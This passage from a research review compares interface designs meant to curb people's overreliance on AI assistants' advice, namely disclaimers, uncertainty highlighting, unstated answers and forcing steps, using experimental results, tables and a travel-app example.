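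The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. Advice was helpful if it would have improved the answer, and unhelpful otherwise. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward the AI's estimate. An asterisk means people followed unhelpful advice significantly less often than they did with ordinary advice.

| Design | Logic, helpful advice | Logic, unhelpful advice | Jars, helpful advice | Jars, unhelpful advice |
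|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38%* | 80% | 58% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37%* | 45% | 45%* |

On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both made people follow unhelpful advice less often. They seem to have made people follow helpful advice less often too, although those drops could be chance. Only the disclaimer reliably improved Bo and colleagues' appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people cannot tell the two apart. The ratio was 1.17 with ordinary advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04).

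The evidence for that success is weak, because Bo and colleagues ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the disclaimer did not reliably improve the ratio on the jar task. None of the designs reliably improved people's final answers on either task. One reason on the logic questions is that a person who switched from one wrong option to another counted as overreliant, although the advice had not made her less accurate.

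Leaving the answer unstated worked especially badly with the jars, where people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Under a looser definition of reliance, which included almost any move toward the AI's estimate, this design reduced reliance on helpful advice from 91 to 67 percent (p < .001). Some people probably did not bother to finish the calculation, so they rejected the advice without knowing what it was.

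The effect of leaving the answer unstated depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the assistant's advice would help in 90 of 100 disagreements with the user. If people responded as they did to the logic questions, this design would make them ignore about seven more pieces of helpful advice (90 × 0.08) and about two more unhelpful ones (10 × 0.19). By these rough figures, it would improve people's decisions only if more than 30 percent of the advice were unhelpful.

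Everyone in this experiment also answered first, which is itself a forcing step, so the results show what the three designs add for people who have already worked on the question. People who ask an assistant without trying to answer may have no view to fall back on when they see a disclaimer.

### Confidence after a bad decision

Bo and colleagues found little sign that people who accept bad advice feel the doubt that might make them go back and check it. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they had made the right choice (p = .02). Within the individual groups, this pattern was significant only with highlighting (p = .03), which is supposed to show people where to be careful.

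The disclaimer did better on the logic questions. People who saw it gained less confidence after following unhelpful advice than after following helpful advice (p = .04). With the jars, only leaving the answer unstated led to a reliably larger rise in confidence after right choices than after wrong ones.

The designs that took the most time were not the most successful. When the answer was unstated, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. The disclaimer added very little time. People in the highlighting group rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did.

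### What highlighting marks

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Bo and colleagues highlighted tokens according to the logarithm of their probability, using pink for values below −0.5 and red for values below −1. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, pink marked tokens with a probability below about 61 percent, and red those below about 37 percent. Participants learned that the colors meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

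Uncertainty about which word to use is different from uncertainty about whether a claim is true. In the power-bank example, the model might have given similar probabilities to "suitcase" and "checked bag", which mean the same thing there. The highlighting would then draw the traveller's attention to a harmless choice of words. If the model had given a high probability to each word of the mistaken reason about keeping the battery away from passengers, that reason would not be highlighted, and she might take this as a sign that it was safe to believe.

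Highlighting worked better in an experiment by Sofia Spatharioti and others, cited by Bo and colleagues, where it reduced overreliance among people using an AI search tool to choose cars. A highlighted figure may have given them something specific to look up, whereas readers learn only that something may be wrong when a phrase in a logical argument is highlighted. For computer code, Bo and colleagues cite evidence that marking the parts a programmer is likely to edit works better than marking the parts the model generated with low probability.

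Better highlighting also depends on better estimates of uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such estimates are harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions.

### Why a standing warning does little

The most familiar disclaimer is a standing note that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which this warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a source-focused intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance.

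A standing warning, like the disclaimer that Luise Metzger and colleagues tested, does not help users decide which answers to doubt or make checking easier. Users who already know that assistants make mistakes learn nothing from it.

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Ángel Cabrera and others in which learning where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. For the traveller, the equivalent might be a note that the assistant often gets baggage rules wrong, next to a link to the airline's page. The link matters too, because in Liao and Sundar's experiment a reminder that people could not act on had almost no effect.

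Bo and colleagues caution that their disclaimer might stop working with repeated use because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They suggest that always-visible disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best, and that designers could vary the wording or show the warning only when errors are likely.

The invented figures below show how often a user would find an error if she checked every answer that carried a warning. The selective warning appears on 100 of every 1,000 answers, and those answers contain 60 percent of the errors.

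| Assistant and warning | Answers with a warning | Errors among them | Checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors in 1,000 answers, standing warning | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 50 errors in 1,000 answers, selective warning | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 5 errors in 1,000 answers, selective warning | 100 | 3 | 3% |

The selective warning is well worth heeding at first. But once the assistant improves, the same warning is right less often than the standing warning was before the improvement. To keep users' attention, warnings would have to become rarer as assistants become more accurate.

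Forcing steps could become less effective in the same way. A person who has answered fifty questions about an AI's assumptions without finding a mistake may start picking the first option each time. There is little evidence either way, because most experiments end within an hour.

### How the designs compare

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and listed explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing as emerging remedies for overreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, from before and after that review, that measured appropriate reliance directly. They classified cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful, but found no effect for two common types of explanation or for showing the AI's uncertainty.

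These verdicts are less firm than they sound. The review cites only one study each for its verdicts on cognitive forcing and showing uncertainty. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used laypeople and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time.

The experiments are hard to compare because researchers count overreliance differently. Suppose someone gives a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. An older measure counts this as overreliance, but a newer one, which Bo and colleagues use, leaves it out because the advice gave the person no reason to change their mind. A design can therefore look better or worse depending on how often people and the AI make the same mistakes.

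Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, criticize a larger body of research for neglecting realistic decisions. They call user engagement "a precious commodity" that requires trade-offs. The lack of realism could bias the results in either direction. Experiments may overstate the benefits of forcing because a paid participant who has to wait for advice will usually wait, while a real user may switch to a faster assistant. They may also understate the benefits because a participant has less reason to think hard than a patient with a worrying symptom.

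In the table below, a dash means that there is no clear result.

| Design | What the user must do | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait or ask (*To Trust or to Think*) | Decide, wait or request advice | Followed less | Followed less | Effort, low ratings | Moderate: 199 people, but similar steps failed in psychiatry |
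| Delayed and selective advice (Kokje) | Make some judgments without the AI | Followed less | Followed less | Lost benefit of good advice | Limited: one type of task |
| Partial explanation (de Jong and colleagues) | Work out the missing part | Followed less than with no explanation | – | Effort | Moderate: two tasks, but full solutions did better |
| Identifying assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Answer a question about the plan | No reliable change from the control group | No reliable change | Little extra effort | Weak: conflicting analyses |
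| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Nothing | Perhaps followed less | No reliable change | Almost none | Mixed: other warnings often failed |
| Highlighting (Bo and colleagues) | Interpret the colors | Followed less on logic questions | Perhaps followed less | Time, low ratings | Mixed: better results in search |
| Unstated answer (Bo and colleagues) | Work out what the AI recommends | Followed less | Followed less with the jars | Up to about twice the time | Limited: one experiment |

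The designs that most clearly reduce reliance on wrong advice tend to reduce reliance on right advice too. They make the most sense where errors are common or very harmful and the user has some way to spot them.

Even a required approval step may not make people check much. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific literature in which people must approve the AI's work at several checkpoints. Of the 63 people who tried it, 35 percent reported high trust in its summaries and reports without additional checking. Participants had used it only briefly, and those who trusted it more also expected it to save them more time. The study had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show whether the checkpoints reduced errors.

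The paper recommends more demanding checkpoints where unnoticed errors would do the most damage, with the evidence shown beside the claims. In the travel app, the traveller could easily click a button marked "I have checked this" without looking. The app could instead show her the airline's rules and ask her to select the line about power banks. She would probably find such a step tiresome when asking how long her flight is, but when she asks about the battery, it would show her the correct rule before she packs.
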